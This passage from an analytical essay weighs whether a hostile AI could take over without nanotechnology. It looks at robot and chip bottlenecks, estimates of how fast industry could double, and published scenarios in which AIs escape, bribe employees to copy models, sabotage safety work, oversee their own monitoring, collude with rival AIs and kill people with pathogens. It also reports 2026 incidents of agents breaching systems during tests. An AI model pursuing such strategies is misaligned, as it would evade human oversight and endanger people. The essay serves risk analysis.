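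Defenders would also have more time than in Yudkowsky's story, because an ordinary pandemic takes weeks or months to spread, and people fall ill at different times in different places. An AI that relied on disease would have to expect doctors to notice, borders to close, and some survivors to know who was responsible.

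## Could robots and ordinary factories replace human industry?

A pandemic that killed nearly everyone would leave power stations, mines and chip plants standing, with hardly anybody to run them. An AI that couldn't build replicators or redesign algae would need robots to do that work. Using robots would require no new chemistry, but today's robots do very little without people nearby.

### What would have to keep running

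An AI needs electricity and working computers, and these depend on much of heavy industry:

- Power stations need fuel or sunlight, spare parts, and repairs to their lines after storms.
- Data centres need cooling and a steady supply of replacement chips.
- Chip plants need very pure silicon, special gases and chemicals, and precise machines that only a few firms know how to make.
- Mines and refineries have to supply metals, quartz and fuel.
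- Ships, trains and lorries have to carry all of this between sites.
- Robots wear out as well, so the AI needs factories for robots and their parts, and robots that can repair other robots.

At first the AI could live on scavenged equipment, and it could stretch the supply by shrinking. Suppose a tenth of the surviving chips fail each year. If the AI can get by on 1% of the chips it started with, it has

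$$t = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9} \approx 44\ \text{years}$$

before it runs out. If a third fail each year, it has about eleven. These figures assume that chips fail at random. If they all wore out after similar use, the AI would have to keep most of them switched off as spares.

A fairly small number of servers might be enough to do the thinking of a large workforce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays by the researcher Damon Binder, uses Carlsmith's estimate that about $10^{15}$ operations a second would match a human brain. A modern server with eight chips does about thirty times that, so on this estimate 33 servers could do the thinking of a thousand people. The estimate is very rough, with a plausible range that spans a factor of ten thousand, and today's AI may use its hardware less efficiently than a brain does. But the largest data centres hold tens of thousands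 of servers.

The robots could also be much less capable if the AI ran on equipment humans left behind. They would have to swap parts between servers, clean solar panels and mend cables, which is easier than running a mine. But the AI would still eventually stop running unless it used the time to start making new chips.

### Why chips are the hardest part

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a complete cycle of chip production without people, in which robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the factories, and the new chips are used to train more and better AI. People mine and move materials in thousands of places, so an AI would have plenty of examples of that work to learn from. It would have far fewer examples of making the most advanced chips, because only a few plants do it.

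In their interview, Cotra and Lee discussed what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. An AI that killed everyone would have the same problem and no people left to help it.

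Cotra gave two reasons to expect an AI to do better. Companies will want to automate this work, so they will probably have trained AI systems to do it. The systems may also be able to learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, even if they do them badly at first. Lee wondered whether automation would be profitable, since chip plants have presumably automated most routine jobs already and need people mainly when a machine breaks. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building many more plants, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that the real obstacle was expertise that is hard to write down.

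Cotra's argument from profit is convincing for the chip plants themselves. It is weaker for their many suppliers because, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out, companies may have less reason to automate those. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work too, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. If she is wrong, an AI might know how to run a chip plant but be unable to get replacement parts for it, such as valves.

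An AI that only wanted to survive could manage with slower chips. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines. Older plants use simpler light sources and produce slower chips. An AI could also draw circuits with beams of electrons, which is far too slow for a business that sells millions of chips but might suit an AI that needed a few thousand. If it had enough spare hardware to last for decades, it could design a simpler supply chain than the ones people have designed to keep costs low. Nobody has shown how simple such a supply chain could be, and even older kinds of chips need very pure materials and very clean rooms.

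### What robots can do in 2026

Companies now make humanoid robots in large numbers, though counts of shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the lowest count, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, along with a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a figure between those two. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). The market researchers' lower figures are probably more reliable, since researchers have less reason than industry bodies to overstate shipments. Chinese firms made more than 97% of the robots, according to *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than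 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (TechNode, 2026).

Robot shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year by one count. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* reports a count by the research firm IDC in which they had more than quintupled. That means they doubled every five or six months. But ordinary factories with human workers built these robots, so these figures don't measure how fast robots could copy themselves. Growth also looks fast when a company has just started. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that one firm doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 in fourteen days. If it kept making robots at the same rate, the next doubling would take twenty-eight days.

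Cotra, who is optimistic about robots, said in the interview that humanoids weren't very useful yet. Liao describes them working on trial factory lines and sorting smartphones at a trade show. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, industry insiders caution that mass-producing robots is not the same as putting them to steady commercial use. Yeniçağ reports that large-scale use in the workforce is expected to begin only in 2027. The founder of Unitree, one of the two largest makers, expects commercial services to adopt robots before industry does, whereas an AI that wanted to replace miners and electricians would prefer that industry adopt them first.

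Factories install far more of the older industrial robots, roughly half a million a year, but most of these are arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed task. Some plants run unattended for long periods. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has left some of its production lines without workers for weeks. People still bring materials and fix what breaks, and Lee expects this to continue for most tasks. A simple machine that does 90% of a job, with a person carrying boxes to it, is cheaper than a humanoid.

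Whether this could change quickly depends on what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly the intelligence controlling them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees and points to what people have done with devices they control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, surgeons have operated through robots, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such limited devices, a sufficiently intelligent AI presumably could too. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, imagines superintelligences directing today's best robots to weld and build, perhaps after first coaching unskilled workers by phone.

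Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem as well. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes the right force. He also worries that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. But he conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

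Binder's examples are good evidence that clumsy hands can do skilled work, but they don't address wear, because people maintained the equipment in every case. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of another robot's time. A fifth of all robot labour then goes on repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots can do nothing but repairs. An AI with human mechanics could manage with unreliable robots, but one that had killed its mechanics would need much more reliable ones.

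### How long would ten doublings take?

China shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, about 80% of the world's total, according to Global Times. Adding the 2026 figures suggests the world had very roughly 50,000 by the middle of that year. If it took 50 million capable robots to replace the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess, the number of robots would have to grow about a thousandfold.

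Those ten doublings would take ten years if robots doubled every year, ten months if they doubled every month, and ten weeks if they doubled every week.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect industry to speed up in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then replace the workers and copy themselves, at first about once a year. Nanotechnology comes last, with machines that might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. The first two stages don't need nanotechnology.

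Binder's essays contain the most detailed calculation of a doubling time. He starts from input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. To these he adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and everything it made went into building more of itself. If $g$ is the yearly growth rate, the doubling time is

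$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

With free labour and factories working around the clock, $g$ is 0.85. Paying for the robots and computers lowers it to 0.79, and more expensive mining and energy lower it to 0.70. Binder then allows for construction time, which lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of about 1.2 years. If people consume part of the output, his estimate of the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years, but an AI with nobody to supply could ignore that adjustment.

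A robot could pay for itself much faster than this. Binder assumes a robot that costs \$30,000 and does \$30 worth of work an hour around the clock, so it earns back its price in about six weeks. The price is realistic, since IDC puts the average price of humanoids sold in early 2026 at \$29,600, but those robots can't yet do the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and concludes that robots could double in number in months, funded by their own earnings. The whole economy would take longer to double, because more robots also need more steel mills, machine tools and power stations, which take longer to build.

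Binder thinks existing technology could cut the doubling time from 1.2 years to between four and eight months if industry were organised around cheap robot labour. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes an industry without offices or other things that only human workers need, where cheaper, short-lived machines replace durable ones and some older methods return. For example, a 1947 steel mill used more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel than a modern one, which suits an economy where labour costs almost nothing. Binder is unsure about several of these changes.

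An engineer commenting on that essay estimated about five weeks, using machine shops built at a fifth of normal size. The engineer argued that most industrial processes speed up as they get smaller, though ovens and electric motors don't, and that the miniature economy could later build a full-sized one. This is one person's rough estimate, but it relies on miniature versions of ordinary machine tools and doesn't require molecular-scale machinery.

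In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for the power supply that could grow fastest. Ordinary solar panels last for decades and take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder designs panels that would last only a year and be more like the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil. The whole system, including storage, power lines and the factories that make everything, could double in ten days to a month. It would use some materials that nobody yet produces on a large scale. The calculation covers only energy, and Binder thinks chips and robots may be harder to scale up.

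| Kind of industry | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Grounds for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, fully automated | About 1.2 years | About 12 years | US input-output tables |
| Existing methods, reorganised for cheap labour | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years | The same tables, with less certain adjustments |
| Miniature machine shops | About 5 weeks | About a year | One engineer's scaling argument |
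| Short-lived solar power | 10 days to a month | 3 to 10 months | Energy and materials; covers the power supply only |
| Machines that copy themselves like fruit flies | 1 to 3 days | 10 to 30 days | Comparison with insects |
| Drexler's replicators | About an hour | About 10 hours | Design calculations |

The fruit-fly comparison appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which also mentions duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under two days. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that huge numbers of fast-breeding, insect-like creatures could merge and transform, as a caterpillar does, into large living robots that then build factories. This is far more speculative than anything in Binder's essays, but it would not need worldwide supply chains, and the commenter thought it easier than nanotechnology.

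### What the growth estimates leave out

Binder assumes that robots can do every job, so we can't use his calculation to estimate when they will. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models a world in which physical work takes much longer to automate than mental work. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard for machines. In the paper's worked example, computers take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92. The gap follows from the example's assumption about how much more computing power physical work needs, so it illustrates a long delay but isn't evidence for one.

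Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot that can do what a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap ones. As evidence, he cites Starship, a company he wrote about roughly six years before the interview, when its robots were carrying lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profits have slowed their spread. His median estimate for fully self-sufficient AI is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

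Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone the growth. He expects AI workers to spread more like skilled labourers arriving in a country than like a new kind of vehicle. If one country banned the robots, another would build them and grow rich. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also expect nearly unlimited demand for a cheap robot that could do most manual work. These arguments about where industry is heading are persuasive, but there is little sign of the change yet. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

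Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That is reasonable for forecasting the economy of 2060, but a few years could be most of the takeover lag.

Slow construction would reduce growth less than one might expect. If finished buildings added two years of waiting, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, and the doubling time would rise from about ten and a half months to seventeen. Binder thinks robot crews could keep most delays far shorter, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. A bigger obstacle is that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

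His answer to the problem of jobs that robots can't do holds for economic growth, but not for a takeover that kills the workers. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he says, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because robots would free everyone to work on that one task. But an AI that had killed the workers would have no one to do it. If the task were essential, such as repairing chip-making machines, industry would stop, even if the economy had been doubling every year.

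Chips are again the weak point. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suspected that leading-edge chip production would limit growth because the industry is very complicated and has long delays. Binder answered that chips make up only a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and builders could make up for delays by expanding chip-making more. The reader still thought chips could become the bottleneck, perhaps at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another commenter suggested that the machines that make the finest circuits might be hard to multiply, but plants for coarser chips would be much easier.

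Binder admitted that he hadn't looked at chips in detail and that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. Input-output tables measure inputs in dollars, so an essential input can look unimportant because it is cheap. They also don't capture what chip workers in Taiwan know. The calculation makes a good case that steel, power and construction could double about once a year, but a much weaker case for chips.

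### How much slower than nanotechnology?

Robots could in principle do all of the industrial work that nanotechnology does in the takeover argument. People already do every part of this work with ordinary machines, so an AI would have to replace the people, not discover a new way to make things. Replacing them is a very large engineering problem, but many companies are already trying to solve it for profit.

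An AI would need people for a long time. If AI develops physical skill along with human-level thinking, as Binder expects, factories could make tens of millions of robots within a few years, with a lot of human help at first. The AI would then need the chip supply chain to run without people too, so five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for the whole process. If Lee is right about hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge, it would take several decades.

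An AI could shorten the wait by striking before it had enough robots and building the rest afterwards. Suppose it had a million capable robots and needed 50 million. Reaching that number would take between five and six doublings, or nearly seven years at 1.2 years each. It might go faster because the robots would inherit human factories and wouldn't have to build their own at first. AI Impacts expects chips to last about seven years too, so the AI would have to ration its hardware. It would also need nearly all the necessary skills on the day it struck.

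Nanotechnology's speed advantage depends on the stage of industry it is compared with. Drexler's replicators could do in ten hours what an automated version of today's economy would do in twelve years, but a mature robot economy might make the gap much smaller. Binder calculates that nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double, because it would need about as much energy for batteries and cables as any other industry. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out doubling in several days, perhaps five times faster than his short-lived solar panels. Free-floating replicators could be faster still, since they carry so little material, but an AI that wanted large data centres would eventually need a power grid too.

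## How do other takeover scenarios manage without nanotechnology?

Robots may need years or decades to replace human industry, but an AI might not have to wait for them before taking control. In most published takeover scenarios, the AI gains control while people still run the power stations and chip plants, and replaces those workers later. Nanotechnology appears late in these scenarios or not at all.

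### Losing control without a plan

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) as an alternative to the usual picture of a powerful AI that surprises its makers and quickly overwhelms everyone. In the first part, AI makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than their real goals, such as less crime. Companies, police forces and governments hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue the measurable goals, until nobody can steer them. In the second part, some systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well until that stops serving them, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Then so many automated systems fail together that people can't recover.

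Christiano gave no timetable and hardly mentioned weapons, so a writer at Vox took his first scenario to be about human irrelevance. In the comments, another researcher, Carl Shulman, complained that Christiano should have made clear that the story leads to robot armies. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the ending. He expected a robot takeover perhaps about a year after people lost the ability to steer events. But he thought AI would take control before it could beat a united humanity in battle, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war".

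*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a takeover that no human or AI has to plan. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and they have less reason to do so as AI fills those roles. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a similar process that ends in human extinction. In its scenario, robots win legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops and cover the farmland, and most of the remaining people starve.

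### Deliberate takeovers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could win by weight of numbers. He assumes that it takes about $10^{30}$ calculations to train the first human-level AI and $10^{14}$ a second to run one copy. A year has about $3.2 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so the computing power that went into training could run

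$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}$$

copies for a year each. That is about 300 million workers, or somewhere between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers and build robots or weapons. Its official owners could be human allies whom the AIs had persuaded, paid or threatened, and to neighbours and police it would look like a business that owned a lot of computers.

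The AI takeover that Critch and Tsimerman describe also depends on human allies. Companies keep their most capable systems in closed facilities, where employees carry out the systems' instructions. A less capable AI that runs a social media service worries that people might switch it off, or die in some disaster and leave it without electricity. It bribes and frightens an employee into copying one of the stronger systems, and the two AIs announce that they control the internet. A large minority of people help them win the war that follows. The AIs keep the survivors comfortable while quietly building a robot economy, then kill them once they are no longer needed.

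*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues, gives dates for a similar sequence. In the version where a fictional American company keeps racing ahead, its AI secretly designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals. By the end of 2027 the successor is advising senior officials, and it gains influence by giving good advice and trading favours. During 2028 America and China set up special zones with few regulations, where AI directs human workers in building robot factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. (In the first half of 2026, companies shipped roughly three to seven thousand humanoid robots a month.) The two countries then agree to replace their rival AIs with a joint one, without realising that the AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt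 down the survivors.

SuperSummary's guide to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gathers money and human helpers, and sabotages rival AI projects. Sable isn't yet a superintelligence and still needs people to maintain its computers, so it causes a pandemic that lets it choose whom to save. One commenter had been telling sceptics a similar story in 2023, about an AI that controls the only medicine. Sable's disease causes cancers, and people turn to AI for personalised treatments. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, every GPU in the world is used to design cures, and robots gradually replace the dead workers. About three years after its escape, Sable improves itself into a superintelligence. It develops nanotechnology only after that, in about a week.

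Sable has some abilities that present systems lack, but the story may not need them. A video version leaves out several, and AI in Context's comparison of the video with the book suggests that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough.

| Scenario | How are people defeated? | Who runs industry meanwhile? | Does nanotechnology appear? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
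| *What failure looks like* | Automated institutions stop obeying, perhaps all at once | People and AI systems together | No | No timetable, but perhaps a year from loss of control to robot takeover |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | AI replaces people in the economy, politics and culture | AI, more and more | Not needed | Slow, with no fixed date |
| Karnofsky | Vast numbers of AIs gather money, allies and weapons | People, who use AI throughout the economy | Not needed | No timetable |
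| Critch and Tsimerman, AI takeover | Bribery and hacking, then a war in which many people side with the AIs | The surviving people, until robots replace them | No | No timetable |
| *AI 2027* | Political influence, then biological weapons and drones | People under AI management, then robots | Not in the takeover | About two and a half years from loss of control to extinction |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Theft, sabotage and a pandemic that makes people depend on AI | People, joined by robots as workers die | Yes, after about three years | A little over three years |

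### Control first, self-sufficiency later

In most of these scenarios, people do the physical work that Yudkowsky once assigned to replicators. AI gets them to do it with wages, advice, threats or political authority, and many never learn whose plan they are serving. An AI that wants to survive still has to become self-sufficient before it kills everyone, but people lose their chance to stop it when it gains control. With fast replicators, the AI would gain control and become self-sufficient at nearly the same time. In *AI 2027*, these events are about two years apart. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that a hostile AI might strike as early as 2030, because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without people. If robots took ten years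 longer, people would live ten years longer but might lose control on the same date.

An AI could be in control while still needing people to keep its electricity on. Dictators also depend on their subjects, and some last for decades because anyone who refuses to obey usually suffers for it alone. Their rule can collapse when the army changes sides, as Romania's army did in 1989. An AI would therefore need robots or loyal people as its soldiers and police long before it needed robots in its mines. This makes the automation of armies especially important in Christiano's account. He imagines military leaders giving an order and finding that their forces ignore it.

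Even without an army, AI workers could be numerous enough to make a takeover hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want people to undo the change.

In another of the futures that Critch and Tsimerman describe, self-sufficiency comes first. Robotics companies can sustain their own mines and factories by 2029. People then start a war between these companies and governments, using means supplied by AI, and one of the combatants releases a pathogen that kills most people.

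### What would people have to accept?

The takeovers in these scenarios don't need Yudkowsky's difficult chemistry, but they do need people to make bad decisions for years. In *AI 2027* the warning signs are not subtle:

- Researchers find evidence that the AI is sabotaging safety work and thinking about takeover.
- Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious.
- A committee of officials and company leaders votes six to four to keep using the AI.
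- The company relies on AI systems to monitor one another, and the newest one designs much of the monitoring.
- China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the American president turns it down.
- Generals agree to let AI make military decisions without a person involved.

Two committee members could have reversed the vote by changing their minds. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote a second ending that branches off at this decision, in which people stay in control, so they evidently don't think an AI that has reached this point must win.

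Kokotajlo and his colleagues give a believable account of why the committee votes as it does, though. The evidence against the AI is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The AI mostly encourages officials to do what they already want to do, so it doesn't have to hypnotise anybody. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the story would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

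People have also accepted uses of AI that once sounded absurd. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Alexander recalls that around 2005 sceptics insisted nobody would let an AI use the internet or interact with a factory. People now let AIs use the internet, and he expects investors to compete to build automated factories. An AI doesn't have to trick people into giving it this kind of access if they can make money by doing so.

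A serious accident might change their minds. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl disaster, even though it happened in another country. But Italy could buy electricity from its neighbours, whereas Christiano thinks a country that held back on AI would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He also points out that if people fix small failures promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more. Karnofsky expects AI systems to cause trouble occasionally, but doesn't think these incidents would make the whole world stop using AI.

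Several incidents in 2026 fit that expectation. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). These cases show that AI agents can enter real computer systems without permission, that hundreds of them can work together, and that their developer may not notice at once. They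 don't show agents building up money, human allies or a lasting base, and METR thought the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation was scored. In response to the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), but it released a more powerful model in September.

### Would rival AIs or governments stop it?

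Many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so a takeover by one system might provoke resistance from the others. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs had more in common with one another than with people and were willing to cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. But he says he is assuming that the AIs coordinate against humanity in order to ask whether they could win, so his argument doesn't show that they would coordinate.

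*AI 2027* explains how rival American and Chinese AIs might cooperate. The Chinese AI realises what the American one is doing because it would do the same. Neither wants a war, so they agree on a joint successor that will serve both their goals. To prevent cheating, each side gradually moves its computers over to the successor. Once most of them have switched, an AI that broke the agreement would have to fight its own side's machines as well as the other's.

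Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's supplement, that AIs could make deals with one another and leave people out. They also think a single AI might get far enough ahead to have no rivals to bargain with. They are replying to some people's expectation that AIs would prefer to make deals with humans, since a war usually leaves both sides worse off than a compromise.

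Leaving people out might be harder than that suggests. The joint successor works only if the AIs can build a mind that reliably keeps to the agreed terms, which is the alignment problem that people in the story have failed to solve. An AI that couldn't solve it either would have to trust its rival. A government could also reward an AI for exposing another one's plot, and an AI with modest goals might find that safer than helping to overthrow humanity. But people might struggle to tell a true accusation from one an AI had invented to get rid of a competitor.

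A takeover could also succeed in some countries and fail in others. In his exchange with Christiano, Shulman imagined AI systems seizing the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control. Christiano thought in 2019 that people would probably solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they could probably still build AIs that would help defend them for a while.

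Governments might try to prevent this by limiting how many powerful AIs exist. Karnofsky worries that the unused computers would then be what Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could rent or hack them, make money and multiply, with little competition from other AIs. That would be harder if governments also tracked who was using large numbers of chips, but Karnofsky thinks the AI's activity could look like people renting servers for financial trading.

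Yudkowsky and Soares are even less hopeful about defences. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they consider tighter checks on DNA orders and a huge effort to secure the internet. They think a superintelligence would find another way to act, such as founding a religion, buying robots to build a secret laboratory, or using a method nobody has thought of. In their view, the realistic time to stop it is before anyone builds it.

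That may be true of a superintelligence, but Sable takes three years to become one. During that time it has to steal computing power, move money, recruit people and get access to laboratories, and investigators could catch it at any of these steps. Yudkowsky and Soares give it several ways to take some of them, so blocking one way wouldn't be enough. But Sable can't reach some military AI projects, because they run on isolated networks. Better security might still expose an AI like Sable during the three years it needs human help, even if it would fail against a superintelligence.

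## Do the alternative routes share the same bottlenecks?

If nanotechnology is impossible, an AI could still try pathogens, robots, political influence or some mixture of them. In the comments on bhauth's *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reader asked how much nanotechnology matters to the danger from AI. A commenter answered that the danger doesn't require it because takeover is "highly disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways and only one of them has to work for the argument to hold. The commenter's example was a society full of household and industrial robots, where a hidden AI hacks the robots and turns them on their owners all at once.

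A disjunctive claim, "A or B or C", is true if any one of its parts is true. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, had already given the argument a more systematic form. He thought a single detailed story could fairly be criticized for containing too many details, so he listed alternatives for each part. An AI might escape, its owners might release it for profit, or it might stay officially confined while everybody follows its advice. It might be dangerously good at hacking, manipulation or biological warfare without being a superintelligence. There might be one such AI or many. Multiplying the options in his table gives more than 300 combinations.

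The logic is sound, because "A or B" is always at least as likely as A alone. How much more likely depends on whether A and B need the same things. Sotala's 300 combinations are not 300 separate chances. The commenter under bhauth's post named a requirement that many routes share. A competent AI, the commenter said, won't openly betray people until it can maintain its computers without them, and AI chips currently require a worldwide economy. If that's right, every form of open revolt has to meet that condition.

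*AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that the number of "ors" is a poor guide to how likely takeover is, because we can describe any event with "ands" instead. "The AI wins if robots or pathogens work" means the same as "people win only if robots and pathogens both fail". The likelihood depends on the probabilities of the individual steps. A plan with ten necessary steps still succeeds about 90% of the time if each step has a 99% chance.

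The same post puts the chance of doom from the first project to build a general AI at 5.25%. If fifty projects each carried that risk independently, the overall chance of doom would be 93%. The post's overall estimate is only about 25%, partly because the outcomes of different projects would be highly correlated and partly because people should get better at alignment with practice.

### How a shared condition changes the odds

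Suppose an AI has five routes to takeover and each has a 20% chance of working. (All the numbers here are illustrations.) If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

Now suppose that all five need the same condition, such as a way to run experiments quickly, and that the condition has a 25% chance of holding. If it holds, each route works 80% of the time. Each route still has a 20% chance by itself, since $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, so somebody who studied the routes one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now

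$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.2^5) \approx 25\%$$

Finally, suppose that nanotechnology alone escapes the condition and has an independent 20% chance. The other four routes together still have about 25%, so the total is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.2) = 40\%$$

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this mixed pattern, in which a disaster happens if two conditions both hold or if a third holds.

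| How the routes are related | Chance of takeover with nanotechnology | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 67% | 59% |
| All five need the shared condition | 25% | 25% |
| Only nanotechnology escapes the condition | 40% | 25% |

Nanotechnology has a 20% chance of working in every row, but removing it lowers the AI's chance of success by eight, zero or fifteen percentage points, depending on the row. If the other routes share a condition that has probability $s$, and nanotechnology has an independent chance $p$ of working, it adds about $(1-s)p$ to the total. Nanotechnology therefore matters most when it avoids a bottleneck that all the other routes share and that the AI probably can't overcome.

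Shared bottlenecks are a familiar problem in nuclear safety. A power station has several backups for its important equipment, such as diesel generators for emergencies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) that one cause can disable several backups together and so "defeat the redundancy". The backups might share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a supporting system. The Commission says such links are often hard to identify, and that analysts who neglect them may underestimate the risk. An AI's alternative routes to takeover are its backups, so anyone who neglects the links between them will overestimate its chances.

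A shared limit also has a drawback for people, because it is a single layer of protection that they would lose for every route at once. In the example with five dependent routes, at least one works 99.97% of the time once the condition holds. *What are the odds?* (2025), a commentary on models of AI risk, contrasts such models with defences against a pandemic. Closing borders and washing hands protect people independently, because whether the government does one doesn't affect whether households do the other.

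### Six limits and five routes

The grid below gives a rough judgement of how strongly each limit would hold back an AI that started with the technology of 2026.

| Limit | Diamondoid nanotechnology | Engineered organisms that build things | Pathogens, then existing robots | Robot industry | Control through people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow experiments | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
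| Manufacturing and transport | Weak once the first machine works | Weak once the first organism works | Strong after the strike | Strong | Weak while people keep working |
| Energy | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Weak while people keep working |
| Chip supply | Weak if the machines can build computers | Moderate, since tissue would have to replace chips | Strong within years or decades | Strong | Weak while people keep working |
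| Need for human helpers | Strong at first | Strong at first | Strong until the strike | Strong for years | Strong throughout |
| Detection | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate until the strike | Strong, unless it looks like ordinary business | Moderate |

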